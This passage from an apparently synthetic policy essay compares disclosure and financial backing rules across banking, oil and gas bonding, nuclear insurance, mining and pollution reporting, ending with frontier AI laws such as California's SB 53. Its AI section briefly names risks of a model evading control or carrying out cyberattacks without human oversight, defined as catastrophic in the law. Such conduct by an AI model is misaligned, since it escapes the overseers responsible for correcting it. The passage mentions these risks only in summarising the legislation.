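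Banks also reduced their capital by about three percentage points of assets. Granja attributes this to depositors, who had demanded a large capital cushion because they could not see what a bank was doing, but accepted a smaller one once they could read its accounts. Disclosure and capital therefore seem to have been substitutes in these markets.

Depositors lose more in a bank failure when the bank has less capital. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that before federal deposit insurance, the assets of failed national banks fetched 52% of their book value on average. If a bank with $100 of assets fails and recovers $52, the depositors lose $25 if the owners supplied $23, and $28 if the owners supplied only $20. But if publication lowers the owners' share from $23 to $20 and also cuts the yearly chance of failure from 1.8% to 0.8%, the depositors' expected loss falls from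 45 cents a year to about 22 cents.

In the model by König and colleagues, disclosure also leads banks to reduce their equity, but at a deposit insurer's expense. Most American states had no deposit insurance at the time, and the few that created it did so only after 1907, so most of these banks had no insurer to bear the expense.

### Why publication worked better than disclosure in the laboratory

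In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, compulsory disclosure reduced neither risk-taking nor insolvencies. One reason for the difference may be that depositors before 1914 had a lot to lose, which gave them good reason to read bank statements. *The Bankers' Magazine* published a guide to reading them in 1878. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the people who funded intermediaries in the experiment could lose their money too.

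In the historical case, depositors who disliked what a state bank reported could also often move to a national bank, since national banks already published accounts and failed less often. In the laboratory, people who refused to fund intermediaries gave up profitable trades. The laws may also have attracted better competitors. Granja found that the number of banks per person rose by about 15% after states introduced publication, possibly because honest newcomers could now show strangers that they were sound. This finding is less secure than the one about failures, since it disappeared after an adjustment for double liability that also halved the sample.

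The publication laws also required bankers to swear that their reports were true, so a false report could lead to prosecution for perjury. Directors who approved a misleading report could owe damages to anyone who relied on it. In a case the magazine described in 1881, a court held directors liable for money stolen from their bank because they had published favourable reports without finding out the bank's true condition. The threat of such penalties gives directors a reason to watch their managers even if few depositors read the newspaper. It may partly explain why the banking results differ from those in the laboratory, where participants could lose money but did not face prosecution.

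Bigoni and colleagues could observe risky choices directly, whereas Granja had to infer them from bank failures. But a publication law might reduce failures by calming depositors, without making bankers more careful.

Correia and colleagues compiled the accounts of about 37,000 American banks between 1863 and 2024, more than 5,000 of which failed. They estimated that before federal deposit insurance, runs on weak but solvent banks could have caused less than 8% of failures if failure itself destroyed none of a bank's value, and 22% if it destroyed a fifth. These figures come from national banks. If state banks were similar, calmer depositors alone could not have prevented half of all failures, so the publication laws probably led to better-run banks.

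The same research casts doubt on whether depositors read the accounts closely. Correia and colleagues could predict many failures from published accounts. Banks with both very weak finances and heavy reliance on expensive funding had more than a 25% chance of failing within three years. Attentive depositors would have left such banks much earlier. Deposits fell by an average of 13% just before a failure, but Correia and colleagues conclude that depositors were often slow to react. Publication may therefore have worked partly because directors feared lawsuits or bankers expected closer scrutiny than they received.

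Investors still respond to disclosures about banks. In January 2020, the European Central Bank published for the first time the extra capital it required from each bank it supervised, based on its own view of the bank's risks. Oxford Business Law Blog's *The Bright Side of Transparency* reports that bond prices responded to differences between the central bank's assessment and those of private rating agencies, and that some banks gained a wider range of investors. This is good evidence that investors learned something, but the study did not measure whether any bank then took less risk.

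### When banks hold more capital

Several studies have found that banks with more capital choose riskier assets, but most of them do not test an ordinary capital requirement. Haufler and Lülfesmann cite two studies of the Troubled Asset Relief Program, through which the American government invested in banks during the 2008 crisis. Black and Hazelwood (2013) and Duchin and Sosyura (2014) both found that banks that received the money took more risk with their assets even as their capital ratios rose.

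The added capital came from taxpayers, not the banks' existing owners, so those owners had little more to lose than before. The rescue may also have convinced managers that the government would help them again. Either could have encouraged risk-taking. These studies are therefore better evidence about bailouts than about a rule that makes owners put in their own money.

Devereux and co-authors (2019) studied the levies on bank borrowing that 14 European countries imposed after the financial crisis. The levies made equity more attractive by comparison. In response, banks used more equity but also bought riskier assets, and their total risk hardly changed.

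Suppose a bank has $5 of equity for every $100 of assets and loses $6 in one year out of fifty. In that year it fails and leaves its creditors $1 short. If it raises its equity to $8 but switches to assets that lose $9 just as often, it fails as often as before and leaves the same shortfall, because the larger loss offsets the additional equity. Someone who looked only at the bank's capital would wrongly conclude that it had become safer.

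A levy also differs from a capital requirement because it raises the cost of borrowing even for banks with plenty of equity, whereas a requirement mainly affects banks that would otherwise hold less than the minimum. The European result is still evidence that banks can offset a rise in equity, as Haufler and Lülfesmann's model predicts.

Other studies are more favourable to capital rules. Haufler and Lülfesmann report that Laeven and Levine (2009) found that stricter capital requirements made banks more stable, and that Beltratti and Stulz (2012) found that they helped banks perform better during the financial crisis. Calem and Rob (1999) and Dias (2021) found that banks at first took less risk as requirements rose, but took more once requirements became very strict. If so, studies of countries or periods with different requirements could easily reach opposite conclusions.

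Long historical records do not resolve the disagreement. Jordà and co-authors (2021) examined 17 countries and found no evidence that banking systems with more capital had fewer crises, but they did find that countries with better-capitalised banks recovered more strongly after a crisis. Correia and colleagues, by contrast, found that American banks with more capital were less likely to fail, and that weak bank finances also predicted waves of failures across the country.

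Neither result establishes what would happen if a government raised the requirement. Countries with riskier banks may demand more capital, so comparing countries could understate its benefit. Comparing individual banks could overstate it, because some may have little capital as a result of losses they have already suffered. Correia and colleagues found that bad loans typically rose and capital declined for several years before a failure, often after a period of rapid lending. Low capital is therefore partly a symptom of the problems that eventually cause a bank to fail.

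### Charging shareholders after a failure

Double liability provides a better test of whether owners become more careful when they have more to lose. Under this rule, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could owe up to another $100 if the bank failed. Most American banks operated under it for over a century, until the reforms of 1933. When Congress applied it to national banks in 1864, Senator John Sherman said it would prevent shareholders and directors "from engaging in hazardous operations".

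Under double liability, owners pay the extra money only after the bank fails, so it cannot help the bank survive. Suppose two banks each have $100 of loans. The first bank's owners have put in $10 and can lose no more. The second bank's owners have put in $5 and must pay another $5 if it fails. Both groups can lose $10, but a loss of $7 on the loans would ruin only the second bank. If banks with double liability still fail less often, it is probably because someone behaved differently.

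In *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021) used this feature to study about 4,200 state banks during the Great Depression. They compared banks in six states with ordinary limited liability, such as New Jersey and Virginia, with banks of similar size in neighbouring states with double liability. They also matched areas within the same Federal Reserve district, because the regional Reserve banks responded to the crisis differently.

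Aldunate and colleagues found that banks with limited liability were 29% more likely to get into serious trouble than banks with double liability. They counted permanent and temporary closures, takeovers, and emergency sales of shares to replace lost capital. Under limited liability, permanent closures were 20% more likely and takeovers 69% more likely. The overall difference remained after they adjusted for local conditions using national banks, which had double liability everywhere.

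In 1928, before the Depression, the banks with limited liability did not have more debt or less cash than the others. They may have made riskier loans that did not stand out in their accounts, or gambled after their first losses. A depositor who compared the two groups' basic balance sheets might therefore have seen no warning. A disclosure rule that requires only simple accounts has the same limit. Giving the owners more to lose does not depend on anyone spotting the difference.

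The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because depositors may also have pulled their money from banks whose owners had less at stake. Aldunate and colleagues interpret the results mainly as evidence about risk-taking, and conclude that capital requirements probably change behaviour as well as absorbing losses. The comparison with modern capital requirements is imperfect because bank managers and directors of the time typically owned many of their bank's shares, so they personally faced much of the extra bill. A rule that charged only outside shareholders might affect managers less.

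Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, compared bankers in New England between 1867 and 1880, when new marital property laws reduced the liability of those who married after the laws took effect. Banks run by managers with reduced liability borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were greatest for the bankers whose liability fell the most, as one would expect if reduced liability was the cause.

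Not every study finds that double liability prevented bank failures. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that it reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. Aldunate and colleagues report that Grossman used state totals from 1892 to 1930. Grossman found that states with limited liability had more failures in normal years but fewer during crises, especially in 1930. Mitchener (2005) found no significant relationship between double liability and failures across American counties from 1929 to 1933. Goodspeed (2019) studied earlier records and found almost the opposite of Grossman's pattern. Limited liability made failure more likely in the Panic of 1837 but not in ordinary years.

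The different methods may explain some of this. State and county totals combine large and small banks, and small banks were much more likely to fail in the Depression. Aldunate and colleagues could compare individual banks of similar size and limit the influence of regional shocks. Their estimate therefore deserves more weight for that period, but it covers only one crisis.

Evidence about other kinds of risk is mixed too. Grossman found that banks borrowed more under limited liability, as did Mitchener and Richardson (2013) in *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?*, but several other studies found no difference or less borrowing. This disagreement is unsurprising because limited liability makes borrowing more attractive to owners but also makes lenders more reluctant, since they have less to claim if the bank fails.

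The same reasoning suggests that giving depositors more protection could make them less watchful. Anderson, Barth and Choi (2018) found that depositors withdrew more money from banks with limited liability during the Depression. According to the Cato Institute, their data cover national and state banks in New York and New Jersey from 1925 to 1932. Anderson and colleagues argue that depositors monitored limited-liability banks more closely because shareholders would owe them less if the bank failed. Aldunate and colleagues think depositors left because the banks were in worse condition. Both explanations may be partly true. If the first is, a financial backing rule can weaken the market discipline that a disclosure rule relies on.

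Double liability also works only if shareholders can pay. Economists have worried that rich shareholders would sell their shares to people with little to lose, but Aldunate and colleagues say the historical evidence does not support this. The rule proved unpopular because, during the Depression, it imposed large bills on people who were already in financial trouble and often had no part in running the bank.

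### Supervision and deposit insurance

Most states began inspecting banks either when they required publication or later, and Granja found that the inspections added no significant benefit. This may be because examiners became too close to bankers they visited repeatedly. But the estimate is imprecise, and inspections could have reduced the failure rate by almost one percentage point, about as much as the more cautious estimates of publication's effect.

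The record of national banks gives some reason to think that good supervision did help. Calomiris, writing as a senior official at the federal agency that supervises them, attributes their lower failure rate to stricter rules and credible supervision. But national banks differed from state banks in several ways at once, including how much they could lend against land, so their record cannot establish how much supervision contributed. Federal examiners may also have been better than state examiners. Granja's result is therefore weak evidence against supervision in general.

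Supervision also complicates the modern evidence on capital. A supervisor who thinks a bank is risky may order it to hold more capital, as the European Central Bank does. Banks with higher requirements will then look riskier than other banks, even if the requirements have made them safer than they would otherwise be.

Deposit insurance makes it difficult to compare the periods before and after 1933. The federal government introduced insurance and closer supervision around the time double liability began to disappear, so any later change in risk-taking could have come from one or more of these changes. Macey and Miller (1992) argued that the country "took a wrong turn" when it replaced double liability with government insurance. Aldunate and colleagues' results support part of this argument, since they suggest double liability made banks safer. But their study does not compare double liability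 with deposit insurance, which protects depositors even when neither the bank nor its shareholders can pay.

Insurance also changes who has a reason to read a bank's accounts. Correia and colleagues found that deposits fell by 13% ahead of bank failures in the period before federal deposit insurance, but by only 2% in the period with it. A publication law that halved failures in the nineteenth century might therefore achieve much less today. Granja is similarly cautious, because banks now sell far more complex products and have many more safeguards than they did then.

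## What records from industries that can harm outsiders show

Most people who lose money when a bank fails chose to deal with it. But an abandoned oil well can pollute the groundwater of neighbours who never did business with the driller, and a reactor accident can force people from their homes whether or not they buy the plant's electricity. Mining falls between these cases because miners choose their employer, but they may know less than the company about the dangers underground and have few other job options.

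A firm's neighbours can sue, complain to officials, talk to journalists or campaign, but unlike bank depositors, they have no deposits to withdraw. They may learn through a disclosure rule that they have something to complain about, and a financial backing rule helps determine whether the firm can pay if they win in court.

### A bond for every driller in Texas

When an oil or gas well stops producing, its operator is supposed to plug it with concrete to prevent leaks. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so an operator with few assets may do better by going bankrupt and leaving the state with an "orphan" well, a nearly pure example of Shavell's judgment-proof problem.

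In June 2001, Texas passed a law requiring all oil and gas operators to post a bond or similar security. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the companies that sold this cover set their prices based on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental costs. The law therefore gave small drillers a reason to behave well before anything went wrong.

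Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the law to study how bankruptcy protection affects safety. The state regulator, the Railroad Commission, enforced the bond requirement as each operator renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The commission had assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose a later one. Firms that renewed in March were much like those that renewed the following February, except that they needed a bond eleven months earlier, so Boomhower could compare the output of firms with and without bonds in the same month.

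For the other outcomes, he looked for sudden changes around the new law and compared small firms with large ones. Large firms already had a lot to lose, so the law should have changed their behaviour less. He defined small firms as the smallest 80% of operators, which each earned less than about $1 million a year. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* adds a comparison with Louisiana, to check that a national change in the oil business had not caused the results.

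Many small firms left the industry. The table gives the percentage of firms already producing before 1997 that left each year. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | 2001 | 2002 (bonds introduced) | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
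| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

In Boomhower's main estimates, departures rose by about 5 to 7 percentage points overall, and the comparison with Louisiana gives an increase of 7.5 points. Departures were unusually low in the following years, so the law may have hastened some that would have happened anyway.

Output from the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the requirement. Licence renewals in the three years before and after had no measurable effect on output. Small firms also gave up leases, the sites they had the right to drill. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 15.6% of leases passed to an unrelated operator during the year of the change, compared with 9% in neighbouring years. Among these firms' most productive leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%.

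Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped altogether, and Boomhower thinks its cost to society may have exceeded its benefit. If so, the bond requirement mostly shut down the kind of activity that it should under Shavell's model.

### How much cleaner the industry became

Boomhower measured three kinds of environmental damage. A blowout is an uncontrolled release of oil or gas from a well.

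| Outcome | All firms | Smallest 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, among firms leaving the industry | Down 65% | Down 76% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down 25% | Down 33% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% | Not measured separately |

The number of wells orphaned each month fell from about 16 to 3. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well does roughly $120,000 in damage, so 13 fewer a month would prevent about $19 million in damage a year. But $109,000 of the $120,000 is the expected cost of polluted groundwater, which depends on uncertain estimates of how often wells leak and how much households would pay to prevent the pollution.

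The blowout result is the weakest. Blowouts are rare, and Boomhower could not reliably match them all to individual companies, so he used statewide totals. Measured against Louisiana, the fall was 51% instead of 69%, and the margin of error runs from almost no fall to nearly 100%. If the law affected only small firms, a statewide fall of two-thirds would also be surprising unless those firms had caused most of the blowouts.

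The results for water violations and orphan wells are more convincing. Large firms' violations barely changed after the law passed, while small firms' fell noticeably. Boomhower also checked every other rule that the Railroad Commission introduced or amended in 2001 and 2002. Most were procedural and seem unlikely to have made the industry cleaner.

### Exclusion or better conduct

A requirement can reduce damage by removing careless firms, moving wells to more careful firms, or making the remaining firms more careful. The American Economic Association attributes the improvement to better practices, lower production by small drillers, and the departure of drillers with the worst records, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

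A rough calculation suggests that departures alone cannot easily explain the drop in violations per lease. Between 2001 and 2002, the yearly departure rate among the smallest 80% of firms rose by about eight percentage points. If the extra firms that left had held 8% of small firms' leases, they would need to have broken the rules about seven times as often per lease as the firms that stayed to account for a one-third drop. The departures came mostly from the very smallest firms, which probably held fewer leases each than the average small firm, so the multiple would have to be even higher.

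Some of the improvement therefore probably came from firms that stayed in business. They may have taken more care, or they may have sold or closed their worst sites, which also reduces the danger to neighbours but does not make a firm more careful.

Another explanation for the fall in orphan wells is that every firm that left after February 2003 had previously obtained a bond. Bonded firms may have been better run to begin with, and someone else's money backed their promise to plug their wells. Firms that left because they could not get a bond had no such backing, and a new requirement does nothing to make such firms clean up before they leave.

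The requirement may also have excluded some firms that were worth keeping. A bond costs more than the expected loss because the seller has to investigate the driller and make a profit. According to an analysis by the Texas House Research Organization, supporters of a 2003 bill to relax the Texas rules argued that many small producers could not find bonds at a reasonable price because of the state of the insurance market after the attacks of September 11, 2001. If they were right, a shock unrelated to drilling affected which firms survived.

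### When the bond is smaller than the bill

Texas bonds were small compared with the damage they were meant to cover. According to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, an operator with one to ten wells needs a $25,000 bond, and the state last revised the bond amounts in 1991. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that an operator with 100 or more wells needs a $250,000 bond, while cleaning up a single well usually costs $20,000 to $40,000. The bond therefore provides $25,000 per well for an operator with one well, $2,500 per well for an operator with 100, and even less per well for larger operators.

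The small size of some operators helps explain how such low bonds could have such a large effect in 2002. The smallest fifth earned less than about $27,000 a year, so a $25,000 bond was roughly a year's revenue for them. Even operators who paid only a premium had to persuade someone to guarantee the bond. Under the same schedule, a company with hundreds of wells posts a far smaller bond relative to its cleanup costs.

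When Weatherly Oil and Gas went bankrupt in 2019, it left Texas with 173 wells that would cost an estimated $13.3 million to clean up. The state settled for $3.5 million. Weatherly had paid its top executives $8.6 million in the year before the bankruptcy.

Bonds are too low elsewhere as well. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared state bond requirements with average plugging costs and found a shortfall in 11 of 13 states. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, estimated that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal land were probably too small to pay for restoring all the wells they covered.

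One reason is that legislators set fixed amounts and then leave them unchanged. In *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers*, the campaign group Taxpayers for Common Sense traces the old federal minimum bonds to 1951 and 1960. By 2019, the average federal bond was $2,122 a well, while the average cleanup cost was $71,000. The government has since raised the minimums to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, and Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026) listed both as in force in July 2026. The $500,000 would pay to clean up only about seven average wells. The federal land agency has proposed returning to the old minimums of $10,000 and $25,000.

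Costs also vary too much for one bond amount to suit every well. *Decommissioning Orphaned and Abandoned Oil and Gas Wells*, which uses data from up to 19,500 wells, reports a median cost of about $20,000 for plugging alone and $76,000 for plugging and restoring the surface. Each extra 1,000 feet of depth adds 20% to the cost, and a few wells cost more than $1 million. A regulator could set a bond for each well based on its depth, age and location, which would also remove the discount for owning many wells.

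Low bonds let a rich company escape the cleanup bill for an oil or gas well by selling the well to a poor company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. The NBER's summary of their paper, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), reports that about 8% of wells change operators in a typical year. Low-revenue wells usually go to a buyer smaller than the seller. Five years after a sale, idle wells were five percentage points less likely to be plugged than similar idle wells that had not changed hands.

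Companies may sell the wells that are hardest to plug, so the comparison does not prove that the sales caused the neglect. Small firms can also have honest reasons to buy an old well, such as lower running costs that let them keep it open longer. But wells owned by small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged, as one would expect if some companies sold wells to avoid the cost. In Texas in 2002, the new bond requirement pushed leases from small firms to large ones. A requirement that applies to whoever owns the well and rises with its cleanup cost would make it harder to profit from selling to someone who cannot pay.

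### How American reactors share the cost of an accident

The United States has had a financial backing rule for nuclear power since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Act combines compulsory insurance with a mutual guarantee and a cap on liability. In 2024, Congress extended the government's authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts in force in July 2025. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance for harm to the public. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor. A 5% surcharge could bring the total to just over $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

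In return for the cap, reactor owners accept all liability for the nuclear damages that courts award to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), they also give up most of their legal defences after a severe release. Victims therefore do not have to work out whether the owner, the builder or a supplier was at fault.

If a reactor accident caused $10 billion of harm, the insurer of the damaged site would pay the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors would split the remaining $9.5 billion, paying $100 million per reactor. If the owner of the damaged reactor had no others, it would pay $100 million, or 1% of the harm, and the owners of the other 94 reactors would pay $9.4 billion. The owner would also lose a valuable plant, but its liability to the public gives it little extra reason to be careful. Its competitors' much larger combined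 share gives them a stronger reason to make sure the owner is careful.

The insurance premium also gives owners only a weak incentive to improve safety. An average site paid about $1.5 million for cover in 2025. A 20% discount for excellent safety would save the site $300,000 a year, which is little for a company that runs a nuclear power station. If the arrangement makes reactors safer, it probably does so through inspections and pressure from other owners.

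### Whether the arrangement made reactors safer

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that insurance helps make nuclear plants safer, and proposes a similar arrangement for AI developers. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability cover, employs specialised engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. Because it has no competitors in this business, it can pay for safety research without a rival using the results for free, and plants can't avoid unwelcome advice by switching to a less demanding insurer.

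The power companies also own a separate mutual insurer that covers their own property. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the companies inspect one another and share good practice. Trout cites a case in which one company did not heed the institute's warnings. The institute then shared them with the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

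These are good examples of insurers and competitors acting as regulators. They do not show how much safer reactors became as a result, because every American commercial reactor operates under the Act, and the government also licenses and inspects them all. The industry founded the institute only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when the Act was already 22 years old. Trout attributes the institute's success partly to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of stricter regulation. Compulsory insurance may have helped, but it was not enough by itself to create that kind of mutual inspection.

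The evidence that the Act gets money to victims is better, at least for small accidents. After Three Mile Island, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. The insurers spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of private cover then available. No accident has yet required the other reactor owners to contribute.

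A much larger accident would severely strain the arrangement. Owners would pay their shares at no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take about seven years. According to media reports, the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which released radiation from three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion.

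Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy because it lets the industry avoid insuring against the worst accidents. Supporters answer that without it, victims would depend on slow lawsuits against a company that might be bankrupt. Trout adds that even without a cap, a company's assets limit what it can pay. If a cap is well above those assets and the law requires insurance up to the cap, the company is responsible for more than it would be under unlimited liability.

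This is a good argument for comparing the cap with what owners could pay instead of with the full damage. It is weaker where the owner is rich, because the cap then protects assets that victims could have claimed. The subsidy also exists whether or not a higher cap would make anyone more careful. Trout expects that raising the cap beyond some very high limit would mainly reduce the amount of activity. In Shavell's model, that reduction can itself be desirable.

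### Safety records in mining companies' accounts

Disclosure rules have a good record in some hazardous industries. After an explosion killed 29 miners in West Virginia in 2010, Congress required mine owners that file reports with the US securities regulator to include their safety records. The mine safety agency already published these records on its website, so the law revealed almost nothing new, but it brought them to investors' attention.

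Christensen, Floyd, Liu and Maffett (2017), in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to follow the disclosure rule with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines, relative to the others. Output per worker fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that some companies gave up a little production for safety.

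Mines report their own injuries, so companies might have lowered the reported number without making their mines safer. This explains the citations less well, because government inspectors issue them. All mines also faced closer attention after the explosion, but comparing the two groups removes any effect that was the same for both. Inspectors may still have paid special attention to the largest companies, which were more likely to fall under the rule.

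Investors appear to have used the information. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices and mutual funds' holdings changed after companies reported orders about imminent danger. Managers may also have become more careful once injuries appeared in a document that shareholders, directors and lawyers would read. In the laboratory experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, by contrast, disclosure did not restrain intermediaries that profited from taking risks. Dangerous mines can lose money through closures, lawsuits and higher wages, so their shareholders have a financial reason to prefer safety.

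### Toxic releases and the problem of self-reporting

The Toxics Release Inventory, the best-known American disclosure rule for pollution, has required many factories since the late 1980s to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half over roughly the first decade.

Journalists and investors both used the figures. In *Pollution as News* (1995), Hamilton found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher releases, and that affected companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions by more than others in the same industry. Because the law applied nationwide, their study compares companies under more and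 less pressure, not factories with and without the rule.

The fall in reported releases probably exaggerates the fall in pollution. Factories have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it, so a factory that drops just below that threshold appears to have stopped releasing the chemical. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A factory that gets below the threshold by using less of the chemical has made a real improvement, but a much smaller one than the records suggest.

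Factories also estimate many of their own releases. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), de Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' reports with measurements from government air monitors. When factories reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show similar ones. The first digits of honestly measured numbers should also follow a known pattern. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit that pattern, although the monitors' readings did. Either sloppy estimates or deliberate lies could produce this result, and both would misinform neighbours.

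### What fracking disclosure did to rivers

Fracking companies extract oil and gas by forcing water and chemicals into rock at high pressure. From about 2010, many American states began requiring them to disclose details of their wells and the chemicals they used. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, studied whether nearby rivers became cleaner. They measured salts characteristic of fracking wastewater in water samples that did not depend on what the companies reported, which avoids the main weakness of the toxic release figures.

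Concentrations of these salts fell after the states introduced disclosure. Companies drilled somewhat less, but most of the improvement came from polluting less per unit of output. They also had fewer spills and used fewer hazardous chemicals, which makes it more likely that they changed how they worked rather than just moving elsewhere.

Bonetti and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to public pressure, which disclosure made easier to organise. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to showing outsiders protecting themselves, since residents and campaigners could complain about a named well without holding shares or making loans. But states often changed other drilling rules during the same years, so disclosure may not have caused all of the improvement. Residents also had rivers they could test and wells they could identify, and the companies kept drilling new wells near people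 who were now watching.

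## Risk disclosure by frontier AI developers in law and in practice

The owner of a computer network that an AI agent breaks into may not know whose model did it, or even that a model was involved, whereas residents near a fracking site could test the river and identify a well as the source of pollution. Lawmakers therefore depend heavily on AI developers to report on themselves. California's SB 53 has required this since January 2026, and according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), it has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. The European Union's AI Act has its own duties for general-purpose models.

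### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Heavier duties apply to "large" developers, whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they test for dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators and manage the risks of using their own models internally.

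When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

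New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same structure but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeated violations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Training threshold | 10^26 calculations | 10^26 calculations | 10^25 calculations |
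| Main public documents | Safety framework, risk summary at release | Safety framework, risk summary at release | Summary of training data |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the Illinois law's requirements as similar to California's, but with added independent audits of safety compliance.

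In December 2026, only the Californian and European duties apply. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit a week later.

The American penalties are small relative to large developers' revenue. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. If an honest report would cost a company $20 million in lost sales, the penalty alone would not make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to catch every omission. Lawsuits under other laws, or the anger of customers who discover a cover-up, may deter companies more.

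### Disclosure before anything goes wrong

California and New York tie most public disclosure to the release of a model, although a company may take much of the risk before then. Under California's SB 53, giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deploying it. A company can therefore train a powerful model, test its hacking skills and use it internally without publishing a report about it. The company's safety framework must cover internal use, but only in general terms.

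Officials learn somewhat more, because a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. New York's current guidance sets a deadline of 30 days after the end of each quarter. If a company assessed a model in early July and started using it immediately, New York might not receive the summary until 30 October, almost four months later. SB 53 does not give the Californian office the power to stop a project, however promptly it receives a summary.

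The EU comes closer to requiring notice of the project itself. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the AI Act presumes a model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training uses more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will be met. It must also evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds. Officials can therefore start asking questions during training, although they learn more from the notice about the project's size than about its dangers.

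### Public reports and confidential filings

SB 53 exempts internal-use summaries and incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and governor an annual report on critical incidents that contains only "anonymized and aggregated information", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). For example, a customer might learn that developers had reported nine incidents, but not that one company was responsible for seven of them.

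Some of this secrecy is justified. A detailed account of a security flaw can help the next attacker, and a company may be more candid if its competitors won't read what it tells officials. But secrecy prevents investors and customers from putting pressure on the company, so the confidential part of SB 53 depends on officials reading the reports and finding some way to act on them.

Companies can also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An implausibly low estimate of the probability of a rare disaster may still be hard to disprove, like the deniable lies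 in Tergiman and Villeval's experiment.

Singer and colleagues present SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for later laws while companies design their own safety practices. By that standard, the law could succeed even if it doesn't immediately make any developer more careful. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, make a similar argument using cybersecurity. American companies long had to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so insurers knew much less about how often the other attacks happened and what they cost.

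### Which incidents count

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it limits to four situations:

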